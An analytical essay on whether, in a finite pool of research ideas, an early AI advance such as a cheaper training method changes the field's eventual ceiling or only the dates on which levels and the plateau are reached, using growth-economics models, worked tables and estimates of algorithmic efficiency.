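# Finite pools of ideas and whether an early AI advance changes the eventual ceiling

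## The question and the terms it uses

Economists who study growth often treat research as a search through a stock of undiscovered ideas. If the stock is finite and a field will eventually find everything in it, then finding one idea early may change only the order and dates of discovery, not what the field ends up knowing. People have recently applied this argument to artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers would rather not speed up progress.

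Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method in 2026 that halves the computing power needed to bring an AI model to a given standard, and that another group would otherwise have published the same method in 2028. In 2027 the early publication makes a clear difference, because anyone who has read the paper can train models with less computing power than they otherwise could have. By 2030 the difference is harder to judge, because the method would have been known by then either way, and what remains of the head start depends on what researchers did in the meantime. Once nobody can find a further improvement, the early publication may have made no difference at all, or it may have changed when the field reached its ceiling or how high that ceiling is. Showing that the ceiling is the same would not show that the field reaches it on the same date.

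### Pools, ceilings and plateaus

An idea pool is the set of improvements that a field could still find. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), an economics survey, uses the image of a fishing pond with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Economists call this effect fishing-out. A pool is fixed if it holds a finite number of improvements and research adds no new ones. Fishing-out does not by itself imply a fixed pool, because ideas can keep getting harder to find without ever running out, as in the usual growth equation.

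A common measure of progress in AI is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. When the required computing power halves, efficiency doubles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which outperforms the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power. The same report cites a 2024 study's estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates ranging from 3 to 60. These estimates vary too widely for any single figure to deserve much trust.

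A field's ceiling is the highest level it can reach on a stated measure with stated resources. The measure matters because different things can level off. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) fitted curves with ceilings to the ideas in 7.2 million computer science papers. They found that the ceiling rose with each breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. But they defined an idea as any noun that appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. Their ceiling therefore limits how many topics a field keeps writing about, and it could rise even if the best models became no more capable.

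Resources matter because some ideas help more when more computing power is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments to suggest that two such ideas could account for most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023. They are the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a rebalancing of model size against training data. If this is right, the height of the ceiling depends on how much computing power the field has, as well as on which ideas are in the pool.

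The plateau date is the date on which the field reaches its ceiling, or a stated share of it such as 99%. The share is there because many growth curves approach a ceiling without touching it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the textbook case. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, where A is the level and k the growth rate. Subtract a term that starts tiny and grows with the square of the level, and the equation becomes

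dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

which produces an S-shaped curve with a plateau at height K. While A is small the extra term hardly counts, so the early part of the curve looks exponential and gives little hint of where K lies. Near the top, growth slows towards zero and the curve creeps upward for ever. The chosen share therefore affects the date a good deal: on this curve the stretch from 99% to 99.9% of the ceiling takes about half as long as the whole climb from 50% to 99%.

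### Two histories on one chart

Two curves can show the field's level over time, with the year on the horizontal axis and the level on the vertical axis. The solid curve is the history in which the method appears in 2028, and the dashed curve is the history in which it appears in 2026. The lead is the vertical gap between the curves in a given year, or how much higher the field's level is with the early idea. The date shift is the horizontal gap at a given level, or how much earlier the field reaches that level because the idea came early. The solid curve is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the laboratory had not published in 2026. Nobody can observe it, so every claim about a lead or a date shift depends on a guess about what other people would have done.

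As an illustration, suppose that at the start of 2025 the pool holds ten improvements, that each one doubles algorithmic efficiency, and that the field finds one by the end of every year. One doubling a year is at the slow end of the published estimates, and it keeps the arithmetic easy. The ceiling is ten doublings, or 1,024 times the starting efficiency, and the plateau date is 2034. The training method is the fourth improvement, due in 2028. Suppose instead that it arrives in 2026, in addition to that year's usual find.

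When the remaining ideas arrive depends on what they require. If each one requires something outside the researchers' control, such as a new generation of chips, they arrive when they would have anyway, and 2028 passes without a new idea. If they require only researchers' time, the people who would have spent 2028 on the method work on the next idea instead, and the six later ideas each arrive a year sooner.

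| End of year | Method found in 2028 | Method found in 2026, later ideas keep their dates | Method found in 2026, later ideas move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 doublings | 3 | 3 |
| 2027 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2028 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2030 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2033 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2034 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In 2027 the lead is one doubling, whether or not the later ideas also arrive earlier. In 2030 it is still one doubling if they do, and zero if they arrive on their original dates. By the end of 2034 the lead is zero in both cases, but the field reaches its plateau in 2033 if the later ideas arrive earlier and in 2034 if they don't. The method came two years early, but no level is reached more than one year early, because the field would have produced the extra doubling in a year anyway.

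That last step, dividing a lead by the field's pace to get a date shift, also works on real data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 AI models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year and that the ten most capable were within about 0.2 units of one another. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 puts the tenth model about four months behind the first. The conversion is the same, although this example compares rival models within one history rather than comparing two histories.

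### The argument in four premises

The claim that an early idea makes no difference in the end needs four premises.

1. The stock of improvements is finite.
2. The early idea belongs to that stock, so other people would have found it anyway.
3. Finding it adds nothing to the stock.
4. The date on which the field finds its last idea does not depend on when it found the others.

Premises 1 to 3 imply the same ceiling in both histories. If the field works through the same finite set of ideas in each, it ends up with the same ideas and therefore at the same level, assuming that the level depends on which ideas the field holds and not on the order in which it got them. These premises don't determine when the field reaches that level. Concluding that the plateau also falls in the same year requires premise 4, which is satisfied only in the table column where later ideas keep their dates.

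Possible combinations of ideas are plentiful, but useful ones may not be. Jones notes that twenty objects can be arranged in about 10¹⁸ different orders, and that a person who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. Jones also repeats a question attributed to the economist George Akerlof, about how many of the combinations are like chicken ice cream. Premise 1 is about useful ideas, and there may be far fewer of those for a narrow goal such as cheaper training of one kind of model.

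An idea can be in the pool without anyone else ever finding it, for instance if the field runs out of money or interest first. Its being in the pool therefore implies that others would have found it only if the field continues until the pool is empty. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord observes that agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that somebody was bound to start it, whereas the phonetic alphabet arose only once. He distinguishes an advancement, which shifts the whole curve of progress earlier by a fixed amount of time, from a speed-up, which compresses the curve so that the gain in time keeps growing. Ord argues that making a breakthrough that raises the pace of progress is an advancement if the breakthrough was going to happen anyway, even though it looks like a speed-up, because the person who makes it has only brought its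 date forward.

Premise 3 concerns what the pool contains, though it is easy to confuse with a claim about how fast researchers empty it. Jones calls the opposite of fishing-out the "standing on shoulders" effect, in which past discoveries make today's researchers more productive. A discovery can do that without adding ideas to the pool, just as a better net empties a pond faster without adding fish. That would be a problem for premise 4 but would not move the ceiling. Premise 3 fails only if the discovery makes it possible to find something that was not in the pool before. A discovery might also shrink the pool. Lu and colleagues argue that a dominant breakthrough does this by drawing researchers away from the variety of approaches that would have produced its successor. As they acknowledge, their evidence for the latest wave, which large language models set off, covers too few years to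 settle the matter.

Premise 4 amounts to saying that something outside the field sets the date of the plateau. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay on whether faster progress is good for humanity, considers the same question for the end of civilisation. If the end comes on a fixed calendar date, as it would with the death of the sun, then moving all progress forward by a year swaps a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final quality. If the end comes from something people invent, it also arrives a year earlier, and humanity just loses a year. The shape of the curve doesn't determine which case applies. For a research field, one likewise has to know what the last idea depends on. If the remaining ideas depend only on researchers' time, nothing outside the field sets the date of the plateau.

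### Why safety researchers ask

AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, often also makes those systems more useful, so safety researchers want to know whether their work is bringing powerful AI closer. The best-known dispute about this concerns early work on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs.

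The height of the ceiling is only part of what they need. Suppose that, in the table above, AI becomes dangerous at four doublings. The field then reaches the dangerous level in 2027 instead of 2028 even if all four premises hold, because four doublings falls within the short period when the early idea gives a lead. If AI becomes dangerous at eight doublings, the field reaches that level in 2032 if the later ideas keep their dates and in 2031 if they move up, so the date depends on premise 4. If the danger begins only above ten doublings, the field never reaches it unless the early idea raises the ceiling, which premises 1 to 3 rule out. Ord, in his paper on intelligence explosions, allows that AI capability might level off only many orders of magnitude above where it started. With a plateau that high, AI would reach most of the levels people worry about while its capability was still rising.

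A year's shift also matters less if all kinds of progress shift together. Forethought distinguishes bringing all progress forward from bringing some kinds forward relative to others. A safety result that brings dangerous capability forward by a month and the means of controlling it forward by a year differs from one that does the reverse, but the four premises don't account for this difference.

Some people in the field think small accelerations do great damage. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, warns that "a slight increase in progress now can lead to catastrophe significantly earlier". Others are reassured by the thought that somebody else would have found the method anyway. In the comments on the forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic inferred from this that the early safety work must have had no net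 effect, good or bad. The reply was that doing things sooner "matters a lot" and is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering.

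## Ideas getting harder to find and ideas running out

Premise 1 is that the stock of improvements is finite. The obvious evidence for it is that research has become less productive. Far more people work on improving computer chips and crops than fifty years ago, and neither improves any faster than it did then. This is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but much weaker evidence that they will run out.

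### The equation economists use

The usual growth equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the records of industrialised countries contradicted this. In his modified model,

new ideas per year = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level the field has reached and L is its research effort. "New ideas per year" means how much A rises in a year, and δ is a constant that fixes the units.

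The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles how much they find in a year. If λ is 0.75, they find only about 1.7 times as much, because some of them are working on the same thing.

The exponent 1−β describes how the level already reached, A, affects further discoveries. Past discoveries can make researchers more productive, but they can also use up the easy ideas, and β measures the balance between these effects. With a constant number of researchers, if β is zero, the amount they add each year is proportional to A, so A grows at a constant percentage rate. If β is between 0 and 1, they add more each year as A rises, but less than proportionally, so percentage growth slows. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, and if β is above 1, they add less each year. Jones uses the fishing-pond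 image only for β above 1.

To see that no value of β produces a ceiling, set λ to 1 and let x be the total effort spent so far. Each extra unit of effort raises A by δA^(1−β), and adding up these increments from a starting level A₀ gives, for any β above zero,

A = (A₀^β + βδx)^(1/β)

Once total effort x is large, the starting level hardly matters and the level A grows roughly as x to the power 1/β. Doubling total effort then quadruples A if β is 0.5, doubles it if β is 1, and raises it by only 15% if β is 5. Even at β = 5, a finite amount of effort can reach any level. The analogy of a pond with 100 fish is misleading here, because such a pond would eventually be empty.

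Percentage growth rates can also make a field look closer to its end than it is. Suppose β is 1, the number of researchers never changes, and they add one unit to a starting level of one every year. Growth is 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 1% in the hundredth, although the level rises by the same amount each year. To keep the growth rate steady, research effort has to grow. Jones shows that if the number of researchers grows at rate n, the level grows at λn/β in the long run.

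### A pool that empties

A fixed pool behaves differently. Suppose that its ideas are all equally easy to find, and that each unit of effort has the same small chance r of turning up any idea that is left. The share of the pool still to find then shrinks by a fraction r with every unit, and after total effort x the share found is

1 − e^(−rx)

Researchers have found half the pool after 0.69/r units of effort and 99% of it after 4.6/r. Doubling their total effort from there raises the share only to 99.99%. In Jones's equation with β = 1, doubling total effort would double the level, however late the doubling came.

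The research effort needed for each doubling also grows differently when the pool is finite. In Jones's equation, each doubling of the level takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before. In a pool of twelve doublings that are equally easy to find, the effort depends on how many are left. On average, the second takes 9% more effort than the first, the tenth takes four times as much as the first, and the twelfth takes twelve times as much. A sharp upward bend in the effort needed per doubling would therefore be a warning that the pool is nearly empty.

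This warning depends on the ideas being equally easy to find. If researchers take the easy ones first, the effort needed per idea in a finite pool can follow almost any pattern, including the steady multiple in Jones's equation. The effort can also rise without a fixed pool, as in the model in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), where researchers draw techniques at random and only a draw that beats the best so far counts as progress.

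### Two fields with the same record

Suppose that in two research fields, the first doubling of efficiency takes one unit of effort and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much as the one before. The open field can keep doubling its efficiency without limit, but the closed field has only twelve doublings, so its ceiling is 4,096 times its starting efficiency.

| Doubling | Effort it costs | Total effort so far | Open field | Closed field |
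|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | finds it | finds it |
| 5th | 5 | 13 | finds it | finds it |
| 10th | 38 | 113 | finds it | finds it |
| 12th | 86 | 257 | finds it | finds it |
| 13th | 130 | 387 | finds it | nothing left to find |

After ten doublings, each field has used 113 units of effort and is 1,024 times as efficient as when it began. An economist who fitted Jones's equation to either record would get a perfect fit with a β of about 0.6. The economist could not tell from the closed field's record that it had only two doublings left.

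The two fields' records still match for a while after the closed field has run out of ideas. The open field takes 130 units of effort to find its thirteenth doubling, and while that effort is being spent, the closed field's lack of results looks like an ordinary wait. Someone comparing the two fields at the tenth doubling would not see a difference until total effort was about 3.4 times as large. That would take about 40 years if total effort grows by 3% a year, or a little over one year if it triples every year.

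Evidence of a ceiling therefore has to come from something other than the record of costs, such as a limit in the thing being improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Ord's paper on intelligence explosions lists other possible limits on AI.

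### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known evidence of falling returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper later published in a journal. It defines research productivity as the yearly percentage growth of some level, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by research effort. Research effort is research spending divided by the average earnings of men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant.

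"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adapts its method for medicine. For drugs, it counts the new medicines the US regulator approved each year, without converting the count to a percentage. For diseases, it estimates the years of life saved by falling death rates and measures research effort by the number of published clinical trials.

| What improved | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
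|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from cancer | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
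| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The chip figure, which Bloom and colleagues repeat in their 2020 article, ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which companies' spending is included. The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the fall for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises. In medicine, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. But Bloom and colleagues found it declining at more than 85% of the individual companies in their sample. The blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States.

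The size of the fall in research productivity also means little unless we know how much the field improved over the same period. It fell by nearly the same factor for chips and soybeans, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while soybean yields did not double even once. Each doubling of transistors therefore needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, β is about 0.2 for chips and above 5 for soybeans.

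With a β above 5, the next doubling is so expensive that farmers and governments may never pay for it. The field therefore has a practical ceiling on any budget they are likely to have, though a larger budget would raise it. In a fixed pool, however, no amount of money would help once researchers had found the last idea.

The chip figures are evidence against the simplest kind of fixed pool, in which all ideas are equally easy to find. In such a pool, research productivity falls in proportion to the share of ideas that remains. An 18-fold fall between 1971 and 2014 would mean that researchers had used up 17/18 of the ideas left in 1971. Those ideas produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, so the remaining 1/18 would have been enough for little more than one further doubling. Chips now hold many times as many transistors as they did in 2014. The figures could still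 fit a fixed pool in which researchers found the easy ideas first.

### Why economists disagree

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated how new knowledge depends on existing knowledge in US companies. They found that companies with more knowledge produce more new knowledge, which is the opposite of fishing-out as they define it. The highest research productivity that any company achieved also rose over time. Research productivity still declined from year to year after they controlled for each company's knowledge and research staff, so they concluded that something other than fishing-out caused the decline.

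This finding is compatible with that of Bloom and colleagues because the two teams tested different things. Klüppel and Knott asked whether existing knowledge reduces the amount that researchers add, which in Jones's equation means a β above 1. Bloom and colleagues asked whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, which any β above zero prevents. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If β is 0.5, for example, researchers add more each year as the level of knowledge rises, as Klüppel and Knott found, but percentage growth still slows unless effort increases.

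Fort and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that growth has become harder to get from ideas. Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort, so their ratio covers both how many ideas the effort produces and how much growth those ideas produce. It would fall if ideas became scarcer, but it would also fall if researchers had as many ideas as ever and companies got less growth out of them.

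Their objection is strongest against the figures for companies and for the whole US economy, where the measured output is economic growth. It is much weaker against the chip figures, since a transistor count is a technical measure and doesn't depend on whether anybody made money from the chips. But counting ideas directly also has a drawback, because the count can hold steady while the ideas become less useful, and premise 1 is about useful ideas.

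Research productivity could also fall because companies use researchers badly. In the model of *Searching where Ideas Are Harder to Find* (2023), established companies hire away the inventors whose work threatens them, which makes disruptive inventions less likely. Growth per unit of research effort would then fall because of who employs the inventors, even if plenty of ideas remained. The paper also reports that disruptive inventions raise later research productivity, which suggests that some discoveries may add ideas to the pool.

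The argument from falling research productivity to premise 1 therefore has two gaps. Productivity may be falling for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find, and even if ideas are getting harder to find, they may never run out. Because the chip and crop figures measure technical results directly, they partly close the first gap, but they don't help with the second.

### Returns to research in AI

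Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation to algorithmic efficiency. They estimate the return to research, λ/β, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, growing effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

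Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others that efficiency triples every year. They measure effort by combining the staff of the leading AI companies, which has grown two- to threefold a year, with the number of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. They settle on a yearly tripling for effort as well, so the return is about 1.

The same division can be done with the figures from Bloom and colleagues if one assumes that soybean yields grew 1.5% a year, the average across their four crops.

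| Field | Growth of the level per year | Growth of effort per year | Return to research | Yearly effort needed to keep the same pace after one more doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 7% | about 5 | 14% more |
| AI algorithmic efficiency | threefold | threefold | about 1 | twice as much |
| Soybean yields | 1.5% | 8% | about 0.2 | nearly 40 times as much |

By these figures, AI software has improved far faster than chips did, but only because effort has grown much faster. The comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues count people and computing power separately, while Bloom and colleagues convert all spending into researchers.

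The AI figure also depends on which estimate of progress is used. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from a 1.5-fold gain per year, for training small models, to a tenfold gain for the whole process of building a model. With effort tripling each year, these give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1. With λ at 1, β could be anything from about 0.5 to 2.7, so nobody can yet say whether AI would pass Klüppel and Knott's stricter test.

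Effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, because AI systems now do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than threefold without a matching gain in efficiency, the return is below 1.

Other researchers also find falling returns in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that progress in algorithms would not keep accelerating with a constant number of researchers unless AI systems contributed to the research. That is consistent with a β above zero. A high β can show that progress takes a lot of research, but no estimate of β could show that the stock of ideas is finite, because the equation used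 to estimate it has no ceiling.

Cunningham and colleagues also write that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the same loss as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A factor of 700 is about nine and a half doublings, or 1.35 a year, which puts AI close to where the two imaginary fields stood when their records were identical. If the real pool held twelve doublings in total on this measure, researchers would find the last one in about 2028 at the average pace so far, and the record up to 2026 need not show any sign of the limit.

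The figure covers only one measure of quality and a model that is small by today's standards. Cunningham and colleagues say a fuller account would include what models can do and how the gains vary with scale. Researchers could run out of ways to reach GPT-2's quality faster while still finding ways to train much larger models more cheaply.

The pace of progress may also change, especially if AI systems take over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would start to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI ability, made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared in 2025. They think this is probably an overestimate, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity,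 but they also think the gain is increasing. If the pool of ideas is fixed, faster research would exhaust it sooner and would also let people discover sooner that it was fixed.

When progress slows because of the searcher's limits, it is easy to conclude that the ideas have run out. In one experiment, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, according to interviews with people who had worked on the problem. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so its exact shape is weak evidence.

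## What sets the height of the ceiling

Finding a field's ceiling requires looking at what limits the thing researchers are improving, because the field's record does not show where the ceiling is. AI has several limits, which may lie at very different heights. Ord lists six places where AI abilities might level off.

Two of the limits would hold for any AI, however people built it. One is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games that favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. The other is the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so if a system with a galaxy's energy would be smarter than one with a single star's, nobody will reach that higher level for a very long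 time.

The other four depend on how people build AI. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The best possible neural network, the type of program behind today's AI, may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Training data lacks much knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on context. Finally, a weakness in the AI that started the process may stall progress below all of these levels.

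Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume that progress would stop only at the limit of intelligence itself, and so treat the final system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If progress stops at a lower limit instead, it could stop at different levels in different histories.

One measure can also have a ceiling when a related measure has none. Reliability cannot exceed 100%, but the average run between failures has no upper limit. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% goes from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, and at 100% the run is infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the average run. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

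The same caution applies to algorithmic efficiency. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at work that no program can score.

### Ceilings in the equations

Jones's equation cannot represent any of these limits, because its falling returns slow progress but never halt it. Ord calls this a byproduct of the simple power law that the models use. Economists assumed this property when they chose the equation, so it is not evidence that real fields have no ceiling.

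It is easy to write an equation that does have one. Ord starts from growth without a ceiling, dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule that gives the pace of progress at each level A. He then subtracts a brake:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Progress stops at the level where f(A) equals K. If K is large, the brake hardly matters at first, and how long it remains hard to notice depends on f. Suppose that AI speeds up its own improvement so much that doubling the level quadruples the pace, so f(A) = A², and that K is one million. The ceiling is then at level 1,000. The brake removes only 1% of the growth at level 100, 25% at level 500 and 81% at level 900. In the S-shaped curve for ordinary exponential growth, it removes 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and half at the halfway point. A field whose growth feeds on itself this strongly would therefore show fewer early signs of its ceiling.

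Ord suggests two reasons progress might slow. A system may run out of room for improvement as it nears some kind of perfection, or its size and complexity may make further improvement harder. The second could stop progress well before the system reached any kind of perfection.

Progress can also run into a limit on its pace, which is easy to mistake for a ceiling. Each round of improvement takes time, and Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for a better way of training models, to decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. If no round can be shorter than a month and each round raises the level by 10%, growth can't exceed 10% a month, but the level still rises without limit.

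Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a similar limit on research effort, in which AI cannot do some research tasks and the people doing them slow down the rest. With Tadepalli's figure for how poorly one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would multiply research output by at most about six, even with unlimited computing power for its share. AI that could do 90% of the tasks could multiply it by up to about 370. An early idea that let AI do more of the tasks would raise this limit, so the field could use up its pool of ideas sooner, but the pool would be no larger.

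### Would somebody else have found it?

Premise 2 is that the early idea was already in the pool, so other people would have found it anyway. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a much more general claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding one line of research over another changes only when each capability arrives. Bostrom expects even a neglected capability to arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding reduce the effort the direct route takes to a tiny amount.

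The conjecture is about capabilities, while premise 2 is about ideas. Even if nobody else would ever have found a particular method for cheaper training, a different method might have saved just as much, and the ceiling would be the same. But the conjecture covers only important basic capabilities. Training a model that can write working software would probably count as one, while cutting the cost of that training by a further 5% probably would not. Two histories could therefore end at slightly different heights even if the conjecture is true. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* words the claim more broadly, to cover every capability the laws of physics allow. That version would rule out even the small differences, but it is harder to believe.

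Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or it might be within reach but never be developed, even though research continues. The second possibility matters more for an early idea, which was evidently not too difficult, since a laboratory has already found it.

Bostrom also allows that research might stop before it is complete, in which case an early idea can leave a permanent gain. In the first section's table, a halt at the end of 2030 would leave the field with seven doublings instead of six if the later ideas had also arrived earlier.

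Research can also stop because the next idea would take more effort than funders will support. Take the imaginary closed field from the previous section, with twelve doublings, each requiring 1.5 times as much effort as the one before. Suppose funders will support up to 60 units of effort for a doubling. They fund the eleventh, which takes 58 units, but not the twelfth, which would take 86, so the field stops at 2,048 times its starting efficiency. If a researcher finds the twelfth idea by luck, without any of that effort, the field ends at 4,096 instead. If she finds the third idea by luck, the field still ends at 2,048, because funders would have funded that idea anyway, since it takes only a little over two units of effort.

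A field can also settle on one approach and neglect another that has more room to improve. Suppose that neural networks can still improve 1,000-fold, while a rival approach is only a hundredth as good today but can improve a million-fold. A company that needs a product next year will choose neural networks. An early idea that doubles the efficiency of neural networks leaves the rival only a two-hundredth as good, so fewer people will work on it. Lu and colleagues proposed this mechanism for whole waves of AI research.

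By Bostrom's reasoning, this neglect only delays the rival, because general progress will one day make it easy to develop. The ceiling would then be lower for some decades but the same in the end. He also notes that one might believe the history of technology has forks, where it could take either path and the resulting systems would be quite different. If it does, an early idea could decide which path a field takes. Bostrom gives no test for telling a fork from a delay, and I know of none that would work while the neglected approach is still neglected.

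The phonetic alphabet arose only once, which suggests that some ideas might never be found if their first discoverer missed them. Most known improvements in AI do not look like that. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and training data. A competent group would probably have found either one by looking at the data or running systematic experiments.

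Ideas that take unusual talent are a harder case for Premise 2. Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation treats all research effort as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is as implausible as Tadepalli thinks, finding some ideas depends on who is searching as well as on how much effort goes in. But AI is a crowded field, and other exceptional researchers could find the same ideas. The tenth-best model was only about four months behind the best on the capability scale described earlier, so rivals either find the same ideas or copy them quickly. Premise 2 therefore looks safe for most improvements in AI, and weakest for a new approach that few people believe in.

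### Which ceilings an early idea can move

Ord's six limits differ in how much they depend on the order of discovery.

| Where progress stops | Could an early idea change the height? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | No. The limit is the same for every reasoner. |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | No, for a given amount of matter and energy. |
| Hardware paradigm | It can't improve the best possible silicon chip, but it can affect whether the industry ever leaves silicon. |
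| Algorithmic paradigm | It can't improve the best possible neural network, but it can affect whether researchers ever look beyond neural networks. |
| Training data | Yes, if it leads people to collect data that nobody would otherwise have collected. |
| Weaknesses of the starting AI | Yes, if it removes or adds a weakness before AI takes over the research. |

A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so it must have some ceiling. Research does not add to that number, so premises 1 and 3 hold for the stock of possible programs. But the number is so large that we cannot infer from it how high the ceiling is or whether researchers would ever get near it.

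### How far away the ceiling is

One way to estimate the distance is to compare how efficiently AI and people learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". They take an earlier estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime, and project that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take about 10²⁹. If GPT-6 were as capable as a person, the person would have learned with 100,000 times less computation. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two are equally capable, and on a figure for the brain that nobody can measure directly.

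Human efficiency need not be the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a neural network can reuse the same connection strengths in many places at once, which a brain can't do. Brains also get very little data for their size. If the best balance between size and data for AI also applied to brains, a brain would need roughly 10,000 times more data than a person gets in a lifetime.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the possible gains beyond the brain. It multiplies the same 100,000-fold gap by a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, taken from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The total is between 10⁹-fold and 10¹⁵-fold, with a midpoint of about 10¹²-fold. In a comment on the work, one of its authors explained that the method involved interviewing people about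 possible gains beyond the brain, asking them to guess the size, and having others review the results. The author called the allowance for improvements that nobody had specifically identified "especially ungrounded".

Progress may also stop well short of the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where it is equally likely to stop after any of the doublings on the way there. A 100,000-fold gap is between 16 and 17 doublings, so on average the field would stop after about eight, which is only about a 300-fold improvement.

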